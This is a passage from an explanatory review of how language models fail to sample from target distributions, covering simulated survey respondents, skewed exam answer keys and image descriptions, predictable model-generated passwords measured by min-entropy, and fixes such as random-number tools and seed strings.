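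The pooled answers had an average TV distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. With 100 draws over five options, a perfect sampler would average at most about 0.08.

To see how much a single persona's answers varied, they paired 20 of the questions with five personas and ran each of the 100 pairs 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 pairs.

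A demographic mismatch between the personas and the people Pew interviewed does not explain the error. When Jang and colleagues drew new personas for each question from the respondents who had answered it, the error was 0.48, not significantly different from before.

A single call that asked for the population's percentages, with no persona, reduced the error to 0.22. This is better evidence of knowledge than GPT-4o's success at describing a 70/30 choice, because the question contains no percentages to copy. But GPT-4o may have learned some of the population's percentages from published polls. Jang and colleagues also warn that descriptions could be less accurate for populations outside the training data.

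The advantage of descriptions does not appear to be limited to questions where the model knows public opinion well. The errors of the two methods were uncorrelated across the 100 questions, and on the 25 that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions still had a lower error than the pooled answers (0.34 compared with 0.49). This result is more convincing because choosing those 25 questions put descriptions at a disadvantage.

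### Why answer probabilities misled earlier studies

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similar gap between describing opinions and simulating them. It used 100 OpinionQA questions, 100 questions from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The models had to reproduce the answers of a group, such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country.

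Each model's answers were measured in three ways: by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, by asking for a list of 30 answers in one reply, and by asking for the percentages directly. The table shows the mean TV distance for four of the five models. The last column shows the distance after the probabilities are rescaled with the temperature that best fits the human answers.

| Model | Percentages | List of 30 | Answer probabilities | Rescaled probabilities |
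|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363, which is better than the unscaled answer probabilities even though it uses no information about the group. Earlier studies had used these answer probabilities to judge how well models represent people's opinions, and so underestimated how much information the models contained about those opinions.

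Meister and colleagues also tested a biased coin with stated odds. As in Jang and colleagues' later tests, the answer probabilities were far from those odds, while lists and stated percentages were much closer.

When a model replies with a single letter, its answer probabilities give the distribution of replies across separate calls. They mislead only when someone treats them as a measure of the model's knowledge. GPT-4's probabilities were mostly too concentrated on a few answers, since a better temperature halved the error. Changing the temperature hardly reduced Llama's error, so its probabilities must also have favoured the wrong answers.

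Even the best descriptions are educated guesses. On the OpinionQA and book questions, GPT-4's percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers guessing the same groups' answers. Meister and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because people are known to guess the opposing party's opinions poorly, and nobody would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

### Varying the prompt to spread the answers

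For uses that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose changing the prompt at random between calls, without adding any calls. Each call uses one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three positions for the persona in the prompt, which gives 36 combinations.

| Model | Pooled answers, fixed prompt | Pooled answers, varied prompt | Description |
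|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The method reduced the error in all four models, including when the personas matched the real respondents. On a subset of 13 questions with GPT-4o, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the full method's improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing both gave 99%, so also moving the persona made almost no difference. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words gave 13%, and using the best temperature gave about 15%.

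Jang and colleagues point out that when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost any added variety brings the pooled result closer to a real survey. A lower error therefore does not show that the new answers are realistic. The researchers ran three tests to find out whether the method adds real structure or only noise.

Two of the tests compared personas by party. The number of questions with a significant difference between Democrats and Republicans rose from 27 to 33 out of 50, whereas noise would have blurred the differences. On the 25 questions with enough data, the direction of the party gap matched Pew's on 19, up from 16, and the correlation with the size of Pew's gap rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Both results point toward structure rather than noise, but three more matches is a small improvement, and a correlation over 25 questions is too imprecise for a change of this size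 to mean much.

In the remaining test, the pooled answers of two open models moved closer to the models' own descriptions, and ended up closer to those than to a uniform distribution. Noise can produce the same result. Suppose a model describes five options as having 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, but always answers with the first. Its answers are 0.60 from the description. If we replace half of them with uniformly random ones, their distance from the description falls to 0.25, which is less than their distance from uniform, 0.40. The test therefore adds little to the party comparisons.

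### Whether a persona should repeat its answer

A persona with six attributes fits a great many people, so answers drawn from that group should vary. But if the persona stands for one person, giving the same answer every time may be correct. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) note that real people mostly repeat their answers when asked again. They tested common ways of adding variety, including a higher temperature, life stories, and an instruction to avoid following the party line. With these methods, Qwen3.8-27B's answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart.

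Splitting the variance of the answers shows what is missing. If $X$ is an answer on a numerical scale,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[X \mid \text{persona}]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid \text{persona})\big].$$

The first term is the difference between the average answers of different personas, and the second is the spread among people who fit the same persona. Suchecki and Florès estimated the first term for 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, using one persona per person and 15 attitude questions. The first term made up 19% of the variance in the human answers, so the other 81% came from differences within a persona and from inconsistency in people's answers.

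The variance between personas was 3.2 times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash as for people, and 2.4 times as large for GPT-5-mini. Repeating the request with the same persona produced only 12% of the variation found within a persona in the human data. These figures imply that Gemini's answers had roughly 90% of the total human variance, so Gemini would have looked almost normal in a check of the overall spread, even though that spread came from exaggerated differences between personas.

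In the same data, the persona explains 19% of the variance, so even a model that knew the exact average answer for every persona would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.192}$, or 0.44, with individuals' actual answers. Gemini reached 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.26. Giving a persona's average answer is a sensible way to guess what one person thinks, but it removes most of the disagreement that a survey measures.

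In American surveys, party has a similarly exaggerated effect. Bang and colleagues found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in models' answers as in people's. The highest figure was for GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answers also varied less than half as much within each party as people's did. But GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, so its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones.

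Bang and colleagues add stable differences between personas. Each persona receives a random level of interest in politics, a set of values, and opinions that may depart from its party's line. Personas that follow politics less depart from it more. The method then makes each persona's answers *more* concentrated, by raising every probability to the power $1/0.15$ and rescaling, and adjusts the totals to match published survey results for each party. Bang and colleagues compared methods at 90% of human stability, using two open models and three surveys. Their method came closest to the human correlations between answers in all six combinations of model and survey, though its errors were still larger than those between two samples of people.

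### What a description cannot replace

A description of the answer distribution is enough when someone needs only the percentages for a question. In an agent-based simulation, each persona becomes an agent whose answer affects what happens next, because the program may store it in the agent's memory or show it to other agents. The simulation therefore needs an answer for each agent, and a table of percentages does not specify which agent holds which opinion.

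Ordinary software could assign the opinions by drawing from the table, but drawing separately for each question would produce respondents whose opinions do not fit together. Bang and colleagues drew answers this way from each party's real percentages, without a language model, and the correlations between answers on different topics were about half as strong as in people. Describing every combination of answers is impractical, since 15 questions with five options each have about 30 billion combinations.

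Varying the prompt gives each agent its own answer, and Jang and colleagues recommend it for such simulations. But the answer then depends partly on an arbitrary choice, such as the order of the options, so an agent asked again could answer differently for reasons unrelated to the simulation. Storing the first answer would prevent this when the same question is repeated, but the agent's answers to related questions could still be inconsistent.

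A simulation can also miss rare events if its agents always take the most likely action. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of withdrawing their savings from a bank on a given day, five will withdraw on average, but ten or more will on about 3% of days, which might be enough to start a panic. If every agent takes the most likely action, nobody ever withdraws. If exactly five agents always withdraw, the average is correct, but the simulation still never has a day with ten or more withdrawals.

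Jang and colleagues suggest that simulations may understate such events, but they did not run a simulation to test this. Most existing evidence concerns how much agents' choices vary. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that agents' responses in its case studies varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, although the simulations reproduced familiar large-scale cultural patterns. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives an example in which human choices clustered at 33, 50 and 66. The model reproduced these peaks but chose the numbers between and around them much less often than people did.

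*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) built personas from the backgrounds and past answers of people in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. The personas did best on questions where people mostly agreed and worst on subjective questions and rare responses. They also failed to reproduce how answers to different questions were related.

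A simulation that misses rare answers can be too volatile as well as too calm. Exaggerated party differences could produce more conflict than a real population would, and agents that favour the same action could all take it at once.

### Other explanations for the errors

Models can misrepresent a population for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as not knowing what people think. This lack of knowledge probably explains much of GPT-4o's error of 0.22 when describing the population. Newer models may know more. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to describe Americans' answers to 59 economic questions. Its error was 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a uniform guess.

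Personas can also add stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues had models answer as Democrats, 25% of the models' answers were "very likely" when asked about reading a book, compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models a group's answers to similar questions reduced the error. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall improvement from personas with several attributes on American data from the World Values Survey. Many results became worse, and the distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

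Suchecki and Florès report that earlier work found that synthetic answers change with the wording of the prompt and the date researchers run it. The improvement from varied prompts is further evidence that wording matters, since a fixed prompt gives every persona the same arbitrary order and phrasing.

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found a strong bias and little variation in models' answers on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed unpredictably between topics. They dispute the explanation critics often give, that the errors come from social biases absorbed in training. A model that consistently favoured one social group should be biased in a more consistent direction. We would expect this pattern if a model settles on one answer per question, although other causes could also produce it.

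Comparing base and aligned models helps isolate the effect of sampling. Grief-Albert and colleagues had three pairs of open models answer Pew questions in their own words as members of different groups, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base models had errors of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the aligned models, even at a temperature of 1.5. When asked for percentages, the aligned models did better than the base models in two of the three pairs and about as well in the third. The aligned models' individual answers were thus less accurate, without a comparable loss of knowledge.

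Some of the base models' advantage comes from spreading their answers across the options. They beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TV distance. But they were also better than the aligned models at reproducing which groups differ most from each other. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the aligned models roughly doubled them.

If a model sampled perfectly from the distribution it describes, its survey error would fall to that of the description. By a rough estimate from Jang and colleagues' data, this would remove half of the error for GPT-4o and the two Qwen models, and a third for Llama. Sampling alone probably accounts for less than this, because descriptions also avoid the stereotypes that personas introduce. The rest of the error would remain even with perfect sampling, because the model's description of public opinion is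 wrong.

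## Exam answer keys, image prompts and passwords

Simulated surveys go wrong partly because nobody knows exactly how a population would answer. The target is clearer when a teacher wants an exam's correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, or when a developer wants half the people in a set of images to be women. After benchmarking models on 15 distributions, Zhao and colleagues tested six of them on two such tasks. Each model wrote 1,000 medical exam questions and 1,000 descriptions of people for an image generator, with a separate call for each question or description.

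### The answer key

Every request for an exam question included an instruction to make the correct answer "evenly distributed among A, B, C, D options". All six models produced answer keys too uneven to be due to chance. gpt-oss-120b put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%.

A student who answers C throughout an exam written by gpt-oss-120b would score about 55% with no medical knowledge, where the teacher intended 25%. The bias also helps students who know some of the material. If a student knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses C for the rest, and C is correct in a share $c$ of the questions, the expected score is

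$$k + (1-k)\,c.$$

If the pass mark is 60%, a student who guesses when unsure has to know 47% of the answers to pass an exam with a balanced key. With gpt-oss-120b's key, a student who chooses C whenever unsure has to know only 12%. The student would first have to learn that C is the most common answer, but could notice this from a practice paper of 20 questions, where C would be correct about 11 times.

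When each question was written in a separate call, the model couldn't see the others, so it couldn't balance the key. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models for many questions at once, including 16 on each of 30 news articles. Without an instruction to balance the key, Llama models often put too many correct answers at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B and C. Almost every model put too few at D. The instruction made the keys more even, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro had almost no bias left on the news questions, though smaller models' keys were still uneven. Models also sampled random numbers more accurately when they generated them in a list than in separate calls.

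An answer key that uses each letter equally often can still be predictable. Tang and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity while the models were writing the question, before any options existed, and the classifiers predicted the position of the correct answer better than chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing that activity moved the correct answer from A to B in up to about 22% of 200 questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that models plan the position in advance. The classifiers could also have detected the topic, which would help predict the position if, for example, a model tends to put the correct answer in the middle when the options are numbers. Either way, the question gives some information about where its answer is.

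Shuffling the options with ordinary code removes both problems. If the code shuffles each finished question separately and updates the key, the correct answer has a 25% chance of landing in each position, wherever the model put it. A 100-question exam would then have 25 Cs, give or take 4. A teacher who wants exactly 25 can shuffle a list containing 25 each of A, B, C and D and use it to assign the correct answers' positions. The order of the options seems to have little effect on difficulty, at least for models. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models by less than one percentage point.

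Shuffling the options can break text that depends on their order. "All of the above" has to stay last, and an explanation that refers to "option B" needs a new letter. Options like "all of the above" are probably rare, since *Prompting the Question* reports them or similar options, such as "none of the above", in only 4 of 300 anatomy questions written by ChatGPT. Another 45 of the 300 questions were reported to have repeated words, a flaw that *Artificial Intelligence Meets Item Analysis (AI meets IA)* lists among those that help a test-wise student. Shuffling doesn't remove the clue if the correct option repeats a word from the question, because the word moves with the option.

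Shuffling also can't make the questions themselves more varied. *Chatbots’ Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions* tested four chatbots with the same prompt, and 94 of the 117 questions they produced were identical or similar to others from the same chatbot. A teacher can use code to pick a random topic from the syllabus and put it in the prompt, but the model still determines the patient, the angle and the wrong answers, and these can't be changed later without rewriting the question.

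### A thousand people in coats

For the image task, the prompt asked for one description of a person wearing a coat and gave target distributions for four attributes. The shares for gender and ethnicity came from the US census. Height was to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven coat colours were to be equally likely.

| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | gpt-oss-120b |
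|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 3.9 cm |
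| Most common coat colour | 14.3% each | green, 54% | green, 28% | red, 39% | green, 96% | green, 55% | red, 54% |

The models did worst on coat colour among the three categorical attributes. Its TV distance from the target averaged about 0.50 over the six models, compared with 0.25 for gender and 0.23 for ethnicity. The figure for ethnicity is lower partly because its target is lopsided, so even a model that described everyone as white would have a distance of only 0.43. People of other or mixed ethnicity, the smallest group, should have appeared about 34 times in 1,000 descriptions, but no model included them more than 3 times.

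The models did about as badly on height as on colour. On the KS test, where a higher score is worse, a model that made everyone 169 cm tall would score about 0.50. Four of the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, so their varied heights matched the target no better than a single fixed height.

Handling four attributes at once does not explain the errors. Zhao and colleagues retested five of the models with one attribute per request, and 19 of the 20 sets of answers still failed. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2's set for gender, in which 51.9% of the people were male. The other four models did worse on gender than they had with four attributes. Llama 3.3's share of men fell from 31.7% to 3.1%, and Llama 4 Scout produced no men.

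The original prompt also contained an example, a Hispanic woman 165 cm tall in a blue coat, but copying it accounts for little of the skew in the answers. The average height was above 171 cm in every model, blue was never the most common colour, and four models produced too few Hispanic people. The example may have contributed to the surplus of women in four of the models.

Shuffling can't help here, because each description has its attributes written into it. Discarding surplus descriptions is wasteful at best. Only 28 of Llama 4 Scout's 1,000 descriptions were of men, so a set with the right gender shares could keep only about 57 descriptions. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, so discarding could not produce the right share of them.

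Drawing the attributes in code before the model writes anything works. The code picks, say, a Black man, 181 cm tall, in a yellow coat, and the model only has to describe him. But the code also reproduces any mistake in the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues' prompt asked for height independently of gender, which makes women of 190 cm as common as men of 190 cm. A developer who wants realistic people would draw the gender first, then a height from the distribution for that gender.

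Code can randomly select only the attributes that someone listed. The model still fills in the person's age, expression and surroundings, and these can depend on the attributes it received. A set that matches census shares exactly on the listed attributes could still show most of its men in offices and most of its women in parks. A developer can add the setting to the list, but the model will still fill in any attribute that isn't on it.

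### Passwords that look strong

In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the security firm Irregular prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please generate a password" in 50 fresh conversations at temperature 0.7. The model returned `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` 18 times. The 50 replies contained only 30 different passwords, and more than half began with a capital G.

None of the 50 passwords repeated a character. Only about 16% of random 16-character passwords drawn from 70 characters have no repeats, so this is another case of a model producing fewer repeats than random sampling would.

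Password-strength meters rated one of Claude's passwords as excellent. KeePass, a popular password manager, put it at about 100 bits, and another meter estimated that cracking it would take centuries. The meters score a single string by its length, its mix of characters and whether it resembles a known word or pattern. They don't measure how often the process that generated the string repeats it. An attacker who suspects that a password came from Claude can start with the one Claude gives most often instead of searching through all 16-character strings.

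### Min-entropy

The standard measure of this weakness is *min-entropy*, which depends only on the most likely outcome:

$$H_{\min} = -\log_2 \max_x p(x).$$

An attacker who knows the distribution guesses right on the first try with probability $2^{-H_{\min}}$, where $H_{\min}$ is the min-entropy, and within $k$ tries with probability at most $k$ times that. Min-entropy equals the Shannon entropy used earlier for random names if the distribution is uniform, and is lower otherwise.

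*Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) explains that cryptographers prefer min-entropy because a secret can have high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess if one value dominates. Suppose a program gives the same fixed password half the time and a truly random 98-bit one otherwise. The password's Shannon entropy is about 50 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because guessing the fixed password succeeds half the time.

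The same formula works for an answer key, where the most likely outcome is the most common letter.

| Source | Share of the likeliest outcome | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random characters from a set of 70 | 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 98 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 1 | 2 of 10 | 2.3 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 18 of 50 | 1.5 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0 | 10 of 10 | about 0 bits |
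| Balanced answer key | 25% | 2 bits |
| gpt-oss-120b's answer key | 54.6% | 0.9 bits |

The password figures are rough because the samples are small. The most common password made up 18 of 50 samples, so its true share is probably between 23% and 51%, which puts the min-entropy between about 1 and 2 bits. Even 2 bits is far too low for a password. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, but that gives little protection when the first guess works about a third of the time.

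Irregular gives a higher figure, 27 bits, which it calculated by adding the Shannon entropy of the characters at each position. This sum overstates the strength of Claude's passwords because it uses Shannon entropy and treats the characters as independent, although the first few largely determine the rest. A program that chose evenly among $2^{27}$ passwords, about 134 million, would almost never repeat one in 50 draws.

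The absence of repeats is weak evidence of security, however. GitGuardian's *the bot fingerprint detecting llm passwords* (2026) extended the test to 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models never repeated one. But a program that chose evenly among a million passwords, which is about 20 bits of entropy, would also produce 200 passwords without a repeat 98% of the time. Irregular used GPT-5.2's token probabilities to estimate the entropy of one of its 20-character passwords at about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length. One of the later characters had a probability of 99.7%.

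All these figures depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model. In Irregular's sample, 21 of GPT-5.2's 50 passwords (42%) began with the same six characters, `vQ7!mZ`. In GitGuardian's sample from the same model, only 6% contained them. An attacker who doesn't know which model or prompt produced a password has to divide the guesses among the possible combinations. If there were 100 equally likely combinations, that would add at most 6.6 bits of entropy, and the password would still be far weaker than a random one.

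### Where the passwords turn up

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords, also searched for model-written passwords among 34 million posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its classifier flagged 28,000, including some in configuration files for live services. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. The true number could be lower than 28,000, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 1,200 would flag about that many.

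The number of passwords generated by language models could grow as AI agents do more work unsupervised. Schneier (2026) points out in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* that autonomous agents will be creating accounts and will need passwords for them. Irregular found that coding agents setting up a database sometimes make up a password and write it into the program without being asked.

Of the three tasks, generating passwords is the easiest to move from the model to code, because no surrounding text depends on the password. Shuffling the characters of the model's password is a poor fix, since code that can shuffle them can just as easily draw new ones. Someone who knew the 16 characters of Claude's most frequent password would face $16!$ possible orders, or about 44 bits, less than half the strength of a random password.

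Code that generates passwords needs a cryptographic random number generator, whose output an attacker can't predict from earlier output. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the models always used Python's `random.randint`, which is adequate for an exam key but not for a password.

Coding agents can already call such a generator with one line of code, but they don't always do so. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, usually did when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but it wrote one itself when Irregular changed the word to "suggest".

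## Drawing with a random-number tool, a seed string or a rejection step

A coding agent that calls a random-number generator gets a fair draw without any change to its weights. Other fixes also leave the weights unchanged, but they differ in where the randomness comes from and how much of the work the model does.

### Turning a random number into a choice

Suppose a request gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding these up in order gives cumulative probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. A random-number generator returns a number $u$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The draw is the first option whose cumulative probability exceeds $u$. If $u$ is 0.83, the draw is the third option, because 0.83 lies between 0.8 and 1.0. That range is 0.2 wide, so the third option comes up 20% of the time.

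GPT-4o applied this rule correctly on the 70/30 choice but still gave the same answer every time, because it made up $u$ itself. With a random-number tool, the tool supplies $u$ and the model only has to apply the rule.

### Nine probabilities, with and without a tool

Foster tested how much this helps by prompting six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The prompt mentioned no opponent or prize. Each model was tested at nine probabilities between 1% and 99% in fresh conversations, with the letters and their order varied. Each closed model gave 120 replies per probability, and each open model gave 480.

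Without a tool, the models almost always reasoned their way to the more likely letter when the odds were unequal. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Correct sampling would have produced it 17% of the time.

When Qwen reasoned before answering, its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7, but only because its immediate answers had favoured the letter named in the prompt, whatever that letter's odds.

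Some models' replies included an imagined random draw. A keyword search found that 64.5% of Gemma's replies stated the result of one, such as a number or a die roll. At least 2,300 of these replies were to requests with unequal odds, and none ended in the less likely letter. Gemma's imagined draws therefore either always favoured the likelier letter or had no effect on the answer.

The next table gives each model's error, averaged over the nine probabilities, in percentage points.

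| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The differences in the first column come almost entirely from the 50/50 requests, since the models behaved nearly identically on the other eight. On the 50/50 requests, Gemini gave the named letter 51% of the time and Nemotron 90%. Gemini's 51% averages two different rates, though, because its choice depended on the order of the letters. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it came second.

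With the tool, all six models came about as close to the stated odds as sampling noise allows. Their final choices almost always followed a simple rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. Sometimes they gave the named letter the top of the range instead of the bottom, which is equally fair if the model chooses the rule before it sees the number. At 50/50, a model that chose the rule afterwards could get either letter. Gemma used the reversed rule in 201 of its 480 decisions at those odds, but it chose the named letter 48.5% of the time, so there is no sign that it picked the rule to favor one letter.

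The prompt presented the tool as optional, but every model used it in more than 99% of decisions. In the matching pennies game, several of the same models often did not use the tool when one action looked better.

### Showing a model its own choices

A record of past choices could also help, as it does in lists. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds, with its earlier choices in the prompt. At 50/50, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Nemotron switched only 41% of the time and chose the named letter 65% of the time.

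All 48 of Gemma's sequences at 50/50 contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen's 48. Ten independent fair flips split five and five with probability

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.25,$$

so only about 12 of 48 sequences should have done so. Anyone who had seen nine of Gemma's choices would have known the tenth.

When the stated probability was one third, Gemma gave the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences; independent draws would do so in about 12. Across all the unequal odds, though, Gemma and Qwen chose the less likely letter only about half as often as they should have, and almost never in the first decision of a sequence. The other four models hardly used the record when the odds were unequal. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, when the expected number was 166.

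### A string in place of a number

A model without a tool still has one source of randomness, the decoder, which makes a random choice at every token. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, propose prompting the model to write a long random string first and then calculate its choice from the whole string, which collects the randomness of many tokens.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had to simulate a fair coin flip. It wrote the string `7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8`. Every character has a standard numerical code (55 for "7", 102 for "f", and so on), and the model assigned heads to an even sum of the codes and tails to an odd sum. Thirteen of the 32 codes are odd, so the sum is odd and the answer was tails.

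For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the model needed a number from 0 to 99 instead of an odd or even sum. It started from 0 and went through another string one character at a time, multiplying the running number by 256, adding the character's code and keeping the last two digits. The first character, "8", has the code 56, so the running number became 56. The second, "s", has the code 115, and 56 × 256 + 115 is 14,451, so the number became 51. After the last character it was 29. The numbers 0 to 29 counted as heads, so the model answered heads.

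The prompt doesn't specify either calculation. DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up the codes when the options were equally likely, and often used the second method, a *rolling hash*, when they were not.

### Why many characters work better than one number

When GPT-4o made up a single $u$, all of the bias in that number carried over into its answer, but calculating the answer from many characters can cancel most of the bias in the individual characters.

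The coin shows how. Suppose the codes are independent and code $i$ is odd with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon_i$. The sum of $n$ codes is then odd with a probability that differs from one half by

$$\left|P(\text{odd sum}) - \tfrac12\right| = \tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}|2\varepsilon_i|.$$

If every code is odd 70% of the time, each $2\varepsilon_i$ is 0.4. A coin based on one character is then off by 20 percentage points, one based on two characters by 8, on five by about 0.5, and on ten by about 0.005. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for more than two options, where the error also shrinks exponentially with the length of the string.

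The characters in a seed string aren't fully independent, because the model generates each one based on those before it. If the last character always made the sum of the character codes even, the coin would land heads every time, even though each character could look random on its own. In 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, Misaki and Akiba found little dependence between the codes of characters up to three positions apart. This check would miss a pattern that spans the whole string, though the accuracy of the model's answers is some evidence against a strong one.

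They also give a guarantee that allows for dependence. It requires a *hash function*, a rule that scrambles a string into one of $M$ numbers, picked at random from a suitable family. Let $C$ be the probability that two separate calls produce the same string. On average over the family, the TV distance of the resulting number from uniform is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{M\,C}.$$

If one pair of strings in 10,000 matches, the bound for a coin is 0.007. The strings look much like the passwords that language models write, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in 18 of 50 conversations. If a model repeated its seed strings that often, $C$ would be at least 0.13 and the bound would be no better than 0.25. Scrambling spreads out the string's existing randomness but cannot add any.

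Misaki and Akiba argue that reasoning can produce random strings even at a temperature of 0, where the decoder makes no random choices. They asked a model for 100 strings in sequence, with the earlier ones in the prompt, and found that the strings were more complex when the model reasoned for longer. But complex strings can still be predictable, since a fresh conversation at a temperature of 0 would begin with the same string every time, apart from rounding differences.

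### How accurate the strings are

Misaki and Akiba compared the string prompt with a plain prompt that also let the model reason. The table shows the TV distance for the 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the other eight with 8% each. Each figure is the average over ten batches of 100 separate calls.

| Source of the draws | 30/70 coin, plain | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
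|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary random generator | 0.040 | | 0.128 | |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length, came close to matching the ordinary random-number generator. GPT-4o did not, but it improved far more on the uneven coin than it had with a sampling algorithm in the prompt.

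The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns. Each program played 100 rounds against a model and could see the full history. With the string prompt, the model's average score was close to zero, the equilibrium result, but it lost more often than it won when given an ordinary instruction to play the equilibrium.

Results were much weaker for continuous distributions. DeepSeek-R1's numbers between 0 and 1 had a KS statistic of 0.220 with the plain prompt and 0.187 with the seed string. A perfect sampler would average about 0.09 with the same 100 draws. So even a model that can use a string to choose among a few options is a poor substitute for a uniform random-number generator.

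### What goes wrong with strings

A longer string holds more randomness but requires more arithmetic. On the nine-option choice, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.446 with 8 characters to 0.141 with 24, then rose to 0.264 with 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to mistakes in the calculation.

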